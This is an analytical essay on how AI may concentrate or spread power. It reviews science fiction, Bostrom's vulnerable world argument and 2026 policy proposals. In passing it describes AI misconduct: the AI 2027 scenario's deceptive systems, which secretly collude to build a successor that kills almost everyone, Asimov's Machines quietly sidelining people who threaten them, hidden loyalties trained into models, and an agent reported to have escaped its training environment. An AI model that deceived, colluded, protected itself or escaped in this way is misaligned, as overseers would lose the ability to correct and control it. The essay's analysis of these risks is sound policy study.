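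International agreements still treat companies differently from states. *Architecture Without an Architect?* notes that in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to bringing their laws on digital technology into line with human rights law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. States have also been inconsistent. In January 2025 the US government adopted export controls on the weights of certain advanced AI models, and the next administration declined to enforce them. A company may therefore keep its freedom of action because governments change their minds, even if it could not resist them.

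Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and count some AI systems as political actors in their own right, beside people, the state and enterprises. They consider something an actor if others have to plan around what it does, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. A system that freezes bank accounts or screens job applicants can meet this test, but a market cannot, because nobody can point to the part of it that made the decision. They don't claim that these AI systems are conscious or should have legal rights.

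The test seems better at identifying influence than sovereignty. A bank can replace a fraud-detection system it dislikes, so the bank keeps final authority. Treating the system as a separate actor could also help the bank avoid blame for decisions that its managers designed the system to make.

The distinction becomes harder to maintain as organisations rebuild themselves around AI. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that staff redesign procedures to suit a system, and other software comes to depend on it, until removing it would be very disruptive. Suppose a tax ministry still has the legal right to switch off its AI agents, but none of its remaining staff know how to collect taxes. Its authority over the agents would then exist in law but be hard to exercise, like a government's authority over a valley that its police no longer dare to enter.

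## How has fiction imagined one owner and many?

In Isaac Asimov's short story *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), the world government of 2052 relies on four enormous computers, called the Machines, to plan production for the world's four regions. It can't manage without them, much like a tax ministry that depends on its AI agents. Famine, unemployment and war have disappeared. Officials remain in office, but the one in Shanghai admits that his job is largely a sinecure because the Machine does all the work.

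Other writers have imagined powerful machines with one owner, thousands of owners or none. Readers can compare their plots more easily by asking who commands the machines, what remains scarce and who settles disputes.

### Four Machines with one aim

In Asimov's story, small things have started to go wrong. A canal in Mexico is two months late, a steel company has produced too much, and output at a Spanish mercury mine has dropped. Deseret News (2026), in an article about AI, describes the Machines as starting to "glitch". Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, fears the same, but when he asks a Machine about the steel, it answers only that "the matter admits of no explanation". Nobody can inspect the Machines to check, because they are beyond human understanding. Mathematicians designed an artificial brain that helped them design a more complicated one, and reached the Machines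 after ten such steps.

Byerley suspects that the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful businessmen who resent taking instructions from a computer, is disobeying the Machines to discredit them. He plans to outlaw the group, but Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him that this will fail because a Machine can learn how far each executive strays from its instructions and allow for it. If a steelworks should produce 100 tons and its director always produces 10 percent more than the Machine asks for, the Machine asks for 91 tons and the director produces about 100.

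Calvin believes the mistakes are deliberate. The engineer in Mexico, the owners of the mine and the directors of the steel company all had links to the Society, and all of them have lost influence. She reasons that the Machines must prevent harm to humanity and that losing the Machines would harm it, so they are gently removing the people who threaten them. Calvin admits this is a guess. Byerley finds the idea horrible, and Calvin replies that it may be wonderful.

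The story separates owning machines from deciding what they do. Byerley remarks that it no longer matters who owns the factories, because every owner has to run them as the Machines direct. Nobody forces the owners to obey, but those who disobey get worse results. *Gradual Disempowerment* described a similar pressure on companies 75 years later.

Each region in Asimov's world has its own Machine, but all four Machines work for humanity as a whole and each relies on the answers of the other three, so the world is less multipolar than it looks. If each Machine had served only its own region, the story might have ended in war. The North is the strongest region, the Tropics are catching up, and some Northerners fear being overtaken. Fearon thought this kind of shift in power could make a state attack early.

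### A war over tungsten

Nobody commands the machines in Philip K. Dick's *Autofac* (1955). During a nuclear war, an institute set up a worldwide network of automatic factories, and the fighting destroyed the knowledge of how to control them. Five years later, the factories still deliver food, clothes and razor blades to the survivors, who want to run industry themselves. The factories will shut down only once people are producing the same goods, but people can't start production because the factories have the equipment and are using up the minerals.

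The survivors try to reject a delivery of milk, saying they would rather go without until they can find cows. A robot sent by the factory replies that milk is essential and that there are no cows.

The survivors then notice that the Detroit and Pittsburgh factories are both short of tungsten. Each factory has its own territory, and machines from different factories normally ignore one another. The survivors collect tungsten from surgical tools, electrical switches and magnets, and pile it the same distance from both factories. Pittsburgh's machines find it first and start carrying it away. Detroit's machines ram them, both sides send reinforcements, and soon factories across the country are choosing allies.

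A heap of scrap metal is easy to divide, so two rational rivals should have shared it. The factories can't, because they are programmed to collect whatever they lack and have no way to bargain with another factory. The shortage brings them into contact, but they go to war because they can't make a deal.

The war frees the survivors from the factories without giving them control of any. Deliveries stop at once. After more than a year, people are living on ragged wheat fields and travelling by horse and cart. When a missile from San Francisco destroys the Kansas City factory, they climb into the ruins to look for usable machines and find mostly melted metal. One sealed level is still working and is firing capsules into the sky. Each capsule releases microscopic machines that begin to build a tiny copy of the factory.

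The survivors had assumed they would inherit the network's machines once they broke its power. Rebels who had to bomb a data centre to defeat its owner would make the same mistake if they expected to use it afterwards.

### One device, then many

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist, wrote two linked stories set before and after a monopoly of force breaks down. In *The Peace War* (1984), scientists at an American weapons laboratory invent the Bobbler, which can enclose anything in an impenetrable spherical shield. The laboratory's administrators use it to seal off the world's weapons and military bases, along with some cities and governments. They call themselves the Peace Authority and rule the world for about fifty years. They outlaw technological progress to stop anyone else from building a Bobbler.

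The original Bobbler suits a monopoly because it needs a huge amount of power and can't make a shield smaller than a house. One of its inventors develops a better version that can make shields of any size, and joins the Tinkers, a rebel group that has secretly kept improving its own technology. They set out to enclose the generators that power the Authority's Bobblers. As Orwell would have expected, the Authority's despotism depends on a weapon that is hard to make and is threatened by one that is easier to make.

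The Authority also misunderstands its own weapon. It thinks everyone inside a shield suffocates, but time stands still there, and the first shields burst after about fifty years. The crew of a military spaceplane comes out alive, and the other weapons the Authority sealed away could also return. A government that had allowed more research might have discovered the error sooner.

*The Ungoverned* (1985) takes place after the Authority has collapsed. Kansas has no government, and its people buy protection from private companies. One has about 20,000 customers, the size David Friedman had guessed for a typical protection agency. When the Republic of New Mexico invades, its army badly misjudges the place, partly because it doesn't expect a single farmer to be so heavily armed.

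The hero, Wil Brierson, is a detective and an insurance agent. Grossberg explains in *Smart self-defense in anarcho-capitalist society* that Brierson's company may have to pay for whatever the war destroys, so it has a financial reason to end the invasion with as little damage as possible. If, for example, it insured farms worth $500 million and expected the fighting to destroy a tenth of them, it would save money by spending less than $50 million to stop the war.

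But the company might save even more by surrendering. If New Mexico promised not to damage any property in return for an annual tax, the insurer would owe its customers nothing unless their policies also covered the loss of their independence. It might lose customers by surrendering, but they would have nowhere else to go if every other company had surrendered too. Grossberg, who founded the group that gave the story an award in 2004, considers the story's stateless society plausible and doesn't discuss this problem.

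Kansas also benefits from the weapons that Vinge gave it, because a farmer who can hold off an army from his own land makes Friedman's hard problem, defence against other states, much easier. But his neighbours would have reason to fear a quarrel with him.

### The Feed and the Seed

Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age* (1995) is set in a future where people can build objects from individual atoms. Homes have matter compilers, machines that can make a meal, a blanket or a toy on request. A compiler works only while connected to the Feed, a network of lines that carries raw material from a central source.

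In the novel, countries have lost much of their importance. Most people belong to phyles, communities that share a culture or set of beliefs and live in separate enclaves around the world. Each phyle has its own rules, and an agreement called the Common Economic Protocol governs property and trade between them. This arrangement resembles the overlapping authorities of Hedley Bull's new medievalism.

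The Feed gives a few organisations power over everyone who uses a compiler. A family can own a compiler and choose what it makes, but whoever runs the Feed can cut the family off. The rich neo-Victorians of New Atlantis depend on the Feed for their position. When Chinese rebels advance on the foreign enclaves around Shanghai, they destroy Feed lines, and the compilers at the other end stop working.

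Some characters want to replace the Feed with the Seed, which would let anyone grow a house or a meal without a connection to a central source. Supporters see the Seed as freedom, but New Atlantis objects that anyone could also grow weapons as destructive as nuclear bombs. The novel ends before anyone completes the Seed, so Stephenson doesn't show which side is right.

A closed AI model works like the Feed, since its developer can cut off any user. An open-weight model is more like the Seed, since nobody can take it back from a person who has downloaded it, but it still needs chips and electricity from somewhere else. In this respect it is closer to a compiler with its own library of designs.

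In the novel, public compilers provide free food, but people are still unequal because land, education and membership of a powerful phyle remain scarce. The main character, a poor girl called Nell who belongs to no phyle, gets ahead only because her brother steals a copy of an interactive book that an engineer had made illegally for his daughter.

### A program that outlives its author

In Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006), Matthew Sobol, a game designer dying of brain cancer, writes a program that starts to act when his obituary appears. It arranges the deaths of two programmers, infiltrates companies and recruits people to work for it. Many companies submit because they fear it will ruin them. The program runs on computers all over the world, so the police have no headquarters to raid.

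In the sequel, *Freedom™* (2010), its followers build local communities that produce much of their own food and energy. They connect through a private network, the Darknet, and fight corporations that have hired private armies. Members rate one another, and the network gives more powers to those who reach a higher level. A farmer who used to depend on a few large companies for seed and fuel could see this as a gain in independence.

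Sobol's communities can decide a great deal for themselves, but their power depends on a program that none of them chose. Sobol designed it, and nobody can vote him out or change his mind. National constitutions also bind people to rules written by people now dead, but most can be amended, and people decide what the words mean in each new case. A program that carries out its own rules leaves less room for either.

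### Scarcity and hidden centres

| Work | Who commands the machines | What remains scarce | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Evitable Conflict* | The Machines, though officials hold the titles | Influence over the future | A world government that follows the Machines' advice |
| *Autofac* | Nobody, since the factories follow old instructions | Minerals such as tungsten | Nobody, so the factories fight |
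| *The Peace War* | The Peace Authority, until rebels build a better Bobbler | Bobblers and the power to run them | The Authority, by force |
| *The Ungoverned* | Individuals and private companies | Security against invaders | Protection companies and insurers |
| *The Diamond Age* | Compiler owners, as long as the Feed is running | Land, education and access to the Feed | Each phyle, with a shared agreement for trade between them |
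| *Daemon* and *Freedom™* | A program that follows its dead author's plan | Food and energy that companies don't control | Members' ratings, within rules that the author set |

In *Autofac* and Asimov's story, scarcity explains why there is a war much better than it explains who rules. With unlimited tungsten, the factories in *Autofac* would have no reason to fight, but the survivors would still have no control over them. Asimov removed almost every shortage from his world, and people still lost their say in its future.

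Vinge and Stephenson describe shortages that someone maintains on purpose. Bobblers are rare because the Authority stops other people from making them. Compilers use common atoms, but most people can get them in a usable form only through the Feed. Export controls on chips work similarly, but only until the other side learns to make its own.

Several of the stories also have a hidden centre, though power in them looks widely spread. Asimov's four Machines share one aim, Dick's many factories follow one set of instructions, Stephenson's compilers, one in every home, rely on a single kind of supply line, and Suarez's independent towns run on one man's program. *The Ungoverned* is the clearest exception, since the farmers and companies of Kansas do not seem to depend on any shared system.

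A useful test of whether many owners are independent is whether one change, made in one place, could stop or redirect all their machines. Fifty governors whose drones all run on one company's software would fail it. Owners who run open-weight models would do better, because the developer can't switch those models off. But if the developer had trained a hidden loyalty into a model before releasing it, every copy would have it, and thousands of owners could be serving somebody they had never heard of.

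The stories don't show how common hidden centres are. Novelists like them because a secret ruler gives the plot something to reveal and the hero somebody to confront. A gripping novel about ten thousand unconnected militias would be much harder to write.

### Can a story be evidence?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned against treating stories as evidence since a talk in 2003, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that people who heard about advanced AI immediately brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He said they treated these stories more like history, as if the events had happened on another planet and might happen again here, though few believed the stories were prophecies.

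Part of the problem is that a good story and a good forecast have different requirements. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, although this may be much more likely than a successful fight against robot warriors. A storyteller also has to commit to details, such as which weapon the hero carries through which door, even if they think five other versions are just as likely.

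These details quickly make a story improbable. If a plot depends on 20 separate details, and each has a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 12 percent. Readers tend to find a detailed story more likely, because the details make it more vivid.

Stories can also narrow a discussion before it starts. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and a novel describes one of them. Yudkowsky argues that most of the work is finding out which possibilities deserve attention. Somebody who begins with *The Matrix* skips that work and asks whether machines will put people in capsules.

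Yudkowsky did this too. He was discussing whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent when somebody cited a character in *Marooned in Realtime*, Vinge's sequel to *The Ungoverned*, who had the most advanced technology but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that they were both arguing about a person who had never existed.

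Some philosophers defend fiction as a kind of thought experiment. Noël Carroll argued in *The Wheel of Virtue* (2002) that novels can clarify concepts as philosophers' invented cases do. Catherine Elgin, in *Fiction as Thought Experiment* (2014), compared stories to laboratory experiments, which also create artificial conditions to make one feature easier to see. Political theory also uses many invented cases, including Nozick's protection agencies and Friedman's France on wheels, which is at least as odd as anything in Dick's fiction.

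A story can be informative when it contradicts a general claim that people had taken for granted. People may believe, for example, that power must be widely held if thousands of people own the machines. *Freedom™* describes a case where this is doubtful. One coherent case is enough to show that the claim needs another condition, even if the case is invented and would rarely occur. By contrast, "Powerful machines may escape their owners' control" fits the objection Jerome Stolnitz made in *On the Cognitive Triviality of Art* (1992), that what people learn from a novel is usually banal once they state it plainly.

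A story is much weaker evidence for a claim about cause and effect, because events in a story often happen because the author needs them to. Vinge could make Kansas defeat New Mexico by choosing who had which weapons, but a real army and a real militia would learn the outcome only by fighting. Nozick's argument has an advantage here because it gives a reason for each step, so a critic can reject a particular step.

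Vinge also argued, in a 1993 essay, that no existing model of reality would be good enough to predict what happened after superhuman AI arrived. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem was often scathing about American science fiction, but he thought the central idea of *The Evitable Conflict*, that a planner could rule through good advice, was valuable for thinking about the future. Readers can examine that idea without believing in robots with positronic brains.

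### Scenarios with dates and numbers

Researchers have recently begun to write stories of their own. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a mostly month-by-month story about an imaginary American company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its research, and China steals one of its models. In late 2027, researchers find evidence that the company's newest system is deceiving them. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

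The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee carries on. The American and Chinese AI systems help their governments negotiate peace, but secretly agree to build a joint successor that serves neither country. In 2030, that successor kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the committee slows down and develops AI that it can control. Humanity survives, but the few people on the committee hold extraordinary power. In the first ending, as in Asimov's story, control is secretly unified, but there are two apparent rivals instead of four regions and the result is much worse.

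Compute is the main scarce resource in *AI 2027*. The scenario puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 12 percent in 2026, close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 10 percent. The writers held about 25 exercises in which people played the roles of governments and companies. They also published the calculations behind their forecasts, which allowed others to find mistakes. In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model behind the scenario's dates, and the writers accepted some of the criticisms.

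The scenario still has to follow one path, or two after it splits. Its writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for the main events, but their median estimates were somewhat later. A forecaster could give one year a 20 percent chance, more than any other, and still expect the events to happen in a different year or never. Readers who remember only the title could easily miss this.

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, shows how well this method can work. Written in 2021, before ChatGPT, it anticipated American controls on chip exports and AI models that reason in text before they answer. It also predicted that AI propaganda and censorship would divide the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, which has happened much less than predicted. Although this record is mixed, it is still useful, and nobody can compile one for *Autofac*.

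Forethought's story about Nathan Reeves and the scenarios by Pavel and colleagues can help a defence ministry notice that it has no plan for a hidden loyalty. They are not meant as forecasts, so the ministry would need other evidence to decide how much to spend on preventing one.

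## Is a world with many owners safer than a world with one?

Bostrom's well-known argument for strong central authority, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), also begins with an invented case, in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In Bostrom's version, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

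Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon using common materials such as glass and batteries. A government that learned of this could ban nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would soon make the same discovery. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom expects that extortionists, fanatics and people who just want to see what happens would destroy many cities. Even in the optimistic version of this scenario, people live without electricity or glass, and the police may execute anyone they catch with the materials.

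Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some future technology will make devastation extremely likely unless governments gain far more control over individuals, over one another, or both. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

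The danger depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities might survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years. Today's cheap drones are easy to get, but each does far too little damage to create this kind of danger. Bostrom mentions vast swarms of killer drones when discussing a different danger, in which states have so much to gain from striking first that one eventually does.

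### The arithmetic of misuse

Suppose that each holder of a city-destroying weapon has a 0.1 percent chance of misusing it in any year. If the holders act independently, the chance that at least one of N holders misuses it within T years is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^(N × T)

Over 50 years, that comes to about 5 percent for one holder, 39 percent for ten and 99 percent for a hundred. These figures change a great deal if holders can deter one another, their targets have defences, or holders tend to act alike.

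| Ten holders over 50 years | Chance of at least one successful attack |
|---|---|
| They act independently, with no deterrence or defence | 39 percent |
| Fear of retaliation cuts each holder's yearly chance to a tenth | 5 percent |
| Defences stop 90 percent of attacks | 5 percent |
| All ten always do the same thing | 5 percent, but with ten attacks at once |

Deterrence works only on holders who care what happens to them. Suppose that fear of retaliation stops 99 of 100 holders, but the last has a 5 percent chance of attacking each year. The chance of an attack within 50 years is still 92 percent. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, which would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide. Halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because for many possible weapons the remaining half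 would be more than enough to cause mass destruction.

Defences have to improve as the number of holders grows. To keep the risk at 5 percent, they must stop 90 percent of attacks if there are ten holders, and 99.9 percent if there are a thousand.

The last row of the table is less reassuring than it looks. If ten armies run the same software, one flaw could set off all their weapons together, so the average number of attacks is the same as if the armies acted independently. Owners may also copy one another, and Bostrom thinks a first attack would give other people the idea.

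The case for central control is therefore much stronger against thousands of individuals than against ten governments, which have cities to lose and can watch one another. The calculation also leaves out what a sole holder might do without rivals. If that holder had a 0.5 percent chance each year of becoming a tyranny that nobody could remove, the chance of misuse or tyranny within 50 years would be about 26 percent. If the chance of tyranny were 0.9 percent a year, a world with one holder would be as likely to end in disaster as a world with ten.

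Tyranny may be worse than the destruction of a city, because people can rebuild a city but may never be able to remove a ruler whose machines reliably obey. Ten owners could become tyrants too, but their subjects might be able to flee to a neighbour or get its help. Nobody has a good estimate of the yearly chance of tyranny, and small changes in that estimate can change whether one owner or many looks safer.

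### Watching everyone

Bostrom thinks states would need to monitor people closely enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an attack if they want to stop individuals from using an easy weapon of mass destruction. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an official, who can talk to the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom calculated that watching the whole world would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1 percent of world output.

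One state that refused to do this could put everyone else at risk, so some technologies would also require an authority able to compel states. Bostrom notes that a sufficiently dominant superpower could serve as that authority, as far as this argument goes.

Bostrom doesn't recommend building any of this and largely leaves aside the arguments against it, though he warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, this could be "game over for political progress". But waiting until the danger is obvious could be too late, because such a system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might spread in days. States could build the system and leave it mostly switched off, but a future ruler would only need to switch it on. If AI also did the officials' work, hardly anyone would be in a position to refuse.

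The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had yet to see data showing that small groups were doing more damage over time through means such as guns, germs or hacking. He also worries that planning around unlikely extremes produces bad policy, much as "bad cases make bad law". Epoch AI's $1,000 browser attacks show that one kind of harm is getting cheaper to attempt, but not that actual damage is rising. The lack of a trend is only limited reassurance, because a discovery like Szilard's imaginary bomb would come without any earlier rise in damage.

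### The case for many centres

Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised and secure AI, argues in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* that people have examined the dangers of many AI owners much more carefully than those of one. A single project could impose its values permanently. Its top jobs would attract ruthless people, because nobody could compete with whoever held them. It would probably also test its systems less thoroughly than an industry of rivals would, so an AI system could deceive it more easily.

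Duettmann also points out that someone has to create the single authority in a world that already has several nuclear powers. Those powers might attack first if they believed that one project was about to take over. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's argument, because trying to prevent a catastrophe could cause one. The problem is less serious if states create the authority by agreement.

History gives Duettmann limited support. The post associates centralised rule with totalitarianism and genocide, but no government has ever ruled the world, so the examples come from states that still had foreign rivals. The actions of those rivals may be better evidence. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany and drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia, but there would be no foreign army to remove a tyrant who ruled the world.

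Naam (2026), a technologist and novelist born in Egypt under a dictatorship, considers concentrated power the greatest risk. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, he argues that several competing companies with closed models are much safer than one company, and that open-weight models add further protection. He says defenders get tools to secure their own systems, and people can use one company's AI to check another's.

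Competition restrains companies because they can lose customers, but it does little to restrain someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. A model that a stranger has modified and runs in private is also hard to check. Naam accepts that misuse will cause damage, as it has with every technology, but says he would reconsider if he believed that a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction. He and Bostrom therefore disagree more about how destructive a widely available tool is likely to be than about principle.

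Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a way to make central control less necessary. In the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Buterin called on developers to favour technologies that help people defend themselves, such as better air filtering against disease and more secure computers. Buterin thought free societies do best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland.

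Some technologies favour defence much more than others. An air filter protects a school from a germ without helping anyone make one, while software that finds security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Bostrom supports slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but warns that this won't be enough if, for some weapons, defence stays harder than attack however advanced technology becomes.

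### Several keys to one machine

Governments can share control of a single weapon, as an alternative to one owner having it or ten owners having one each. Suppose five governments each hold a key to it. Each has a 10 percent chance of supporting a harmful use and a 10 percent chance of blocking a necessary one, independently of the others.

| Keys needed to use the system | Chance of a harmful use | Chance of blocking a necessary use |
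|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41 percent | 0.001 percent |
| Three of five | 0.9 percent | 0.9 percent |
| Five of five | 0.001 percent | 41 percent |

Requiring three keys keeps both figures in the middle row low, but only because the governments make mistakes independently. If all five follow the advice of the same AI model, each figure could rise to 10 percent.

A shared international AI project would empower its member states, particularly small ones that could never afford their own frontier model. It would also give a great deal of power to the country hosting the data centre, because soldiers could seize the building regardless of the project's voting rules. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls worked, but the Soviet Union wanted it to disarm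 first, and the plan failed. The country leading in AI might make a similar offer, and its rivals might reject it too.

Buterin suggested in 2025 that AI chips could stop working unless they received approval every week from three international bodies. The approval would apply to every chip or to none, so nobody could use it to switch off only a rival's chips. This system would let the world pause AI in an emergency without putting anyone in charge of it. If all three approvals were necessary, however, any one body could stop the world's AI by refusing. Older chips would also keep running, which would help whoever had stockpiled them.

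A country that buys military AI from several companies is less likely to lose its whole force at once. Suppose that each supplier's model has an independent 10 percent chance of containing a hidden loyalty. If one company supplies every drone, the entire fleet has a 10 percent chance of being compromised. If three companies supply a third each, that chance falls to 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one part is compromised rises to 27 percent. The country would therefore need to be able to survive a third of its drones being turned against it.

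Having several suppliers also gives a government more power, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. A president who wanted illegal orders carried out could turn to a more willing supplier, unless the legislature had imposed the same limits on all suppliers.

Courts and legislatures could also have AI as capable as the executive's. A parliamentary committee with enough agents could check every drone contract and software change, where human staff might manage only a sample. This would be a weak check if the president's party controlled the committee, and a ministry could withhold records or limit the committee's compute. Discovering a plot would not by itself stop the drones, so a court might also need to hold one of the keys required for certain actions, such as using armed drones inside the country.

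A developer can release a model in stages, first to selected defenders, then to paying customers and perhaps finally to everyone. This gives the developer power, because it chooses who gets access first. Staged release fails if somebody else publishes an equivalent model during the early stages. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages from February to November 2019, but in August two researchers from Brown University published their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Because open-weight models are now only months behind the leading models, defenders may have to finish their repairs quickly.

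For some technologies, governments could restrict a single dangerous step and leave the rest open. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories wouldn't need their own synthesis machines. Most biologists could work much as before, but the companies and their regulators would gain the power to refuse customers. The arrangement would fail if somebody could still buy or build a machine elsewhere. AI models are harder to restrict this way because the same model can help a doctor, a programmer and a bomb-maker.

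### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's response

In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that the company wanted power to be widely distributed, but also wanted an international organisation that could help slow frontier development when necessary. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting, with the United States in the lead.

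On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

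OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, as a shared measure of progress. A model with a perplexity of eight is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, and better models have lower scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that perplexity is a much better basis for limits than compute alone. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same chips, which a limit on compute would not account for.

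Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he points out that the score covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company that had reached a limit based on the score could still improve its models that way. Kaplan considers the score an excellent research tool, but thinks any system of limits based on it would have to make up for its drawbacks.

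A limit would also change who holds the most capable models. Suppose one company reaches it in January, a second in June and a third in September. If the first has to wait until October, all three will have equally capable models. That makes a takeover by one company less likely, but it also gives thieves three companies to steal from. Companies that never signed the agreement could also catch up and then exceed the limit.

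OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if one didn't. Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. OpenAI says that after an AI agent broke out of its restricted training environment in September, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, although it lost ground to competitors by doing so. This shows that a company can pause for a while on its own, but companies will find it much harder to keep waiting if they can't tell whether their rivals are waiting too.

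Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much AI research is done by AI. This would give outsiders some power over the company, particularly if they could publish their findings. But Anthropic could end their access unless a law required it.

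Some critics suspect the companies have another motive. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, argued in September that the American giants would love to stop fighting one another and get protection from China, and that talk of danger might help them. A shared limit could serve that purpose if safety tests were too expensive for small companies, or if the leading companies wrote the tests themselves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the text of the November proposal, says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Regulators could preserve that competition by applying the limits only to the most capable models and having an independent body write the rules.

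### Britain's Manchester Compact

On the day of OpenAI's proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in AI systems.

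Burnham was responding partly to a letter from AISI. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript in which the prime minister reads from it. AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development, but that how far this would go was highly uncertain.

The compact could give a say to countries that have no frontier AI company, and incident reports would help them learn about dangers that companies might prefer to hide. But the G20 decides by consensus and cannot force its members to keep their promises. The United States and China could each insist on weaker wording, or sign and then do little.

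The principle of human control also doesn't specify how many humans should have that control. A dictator whose police drones obeyed every order would satisfy it, and so would a company run by one person with a million AI agents. To protect people from either, the compact would need rules about who may give orders to the machines and who may cancel those orders.
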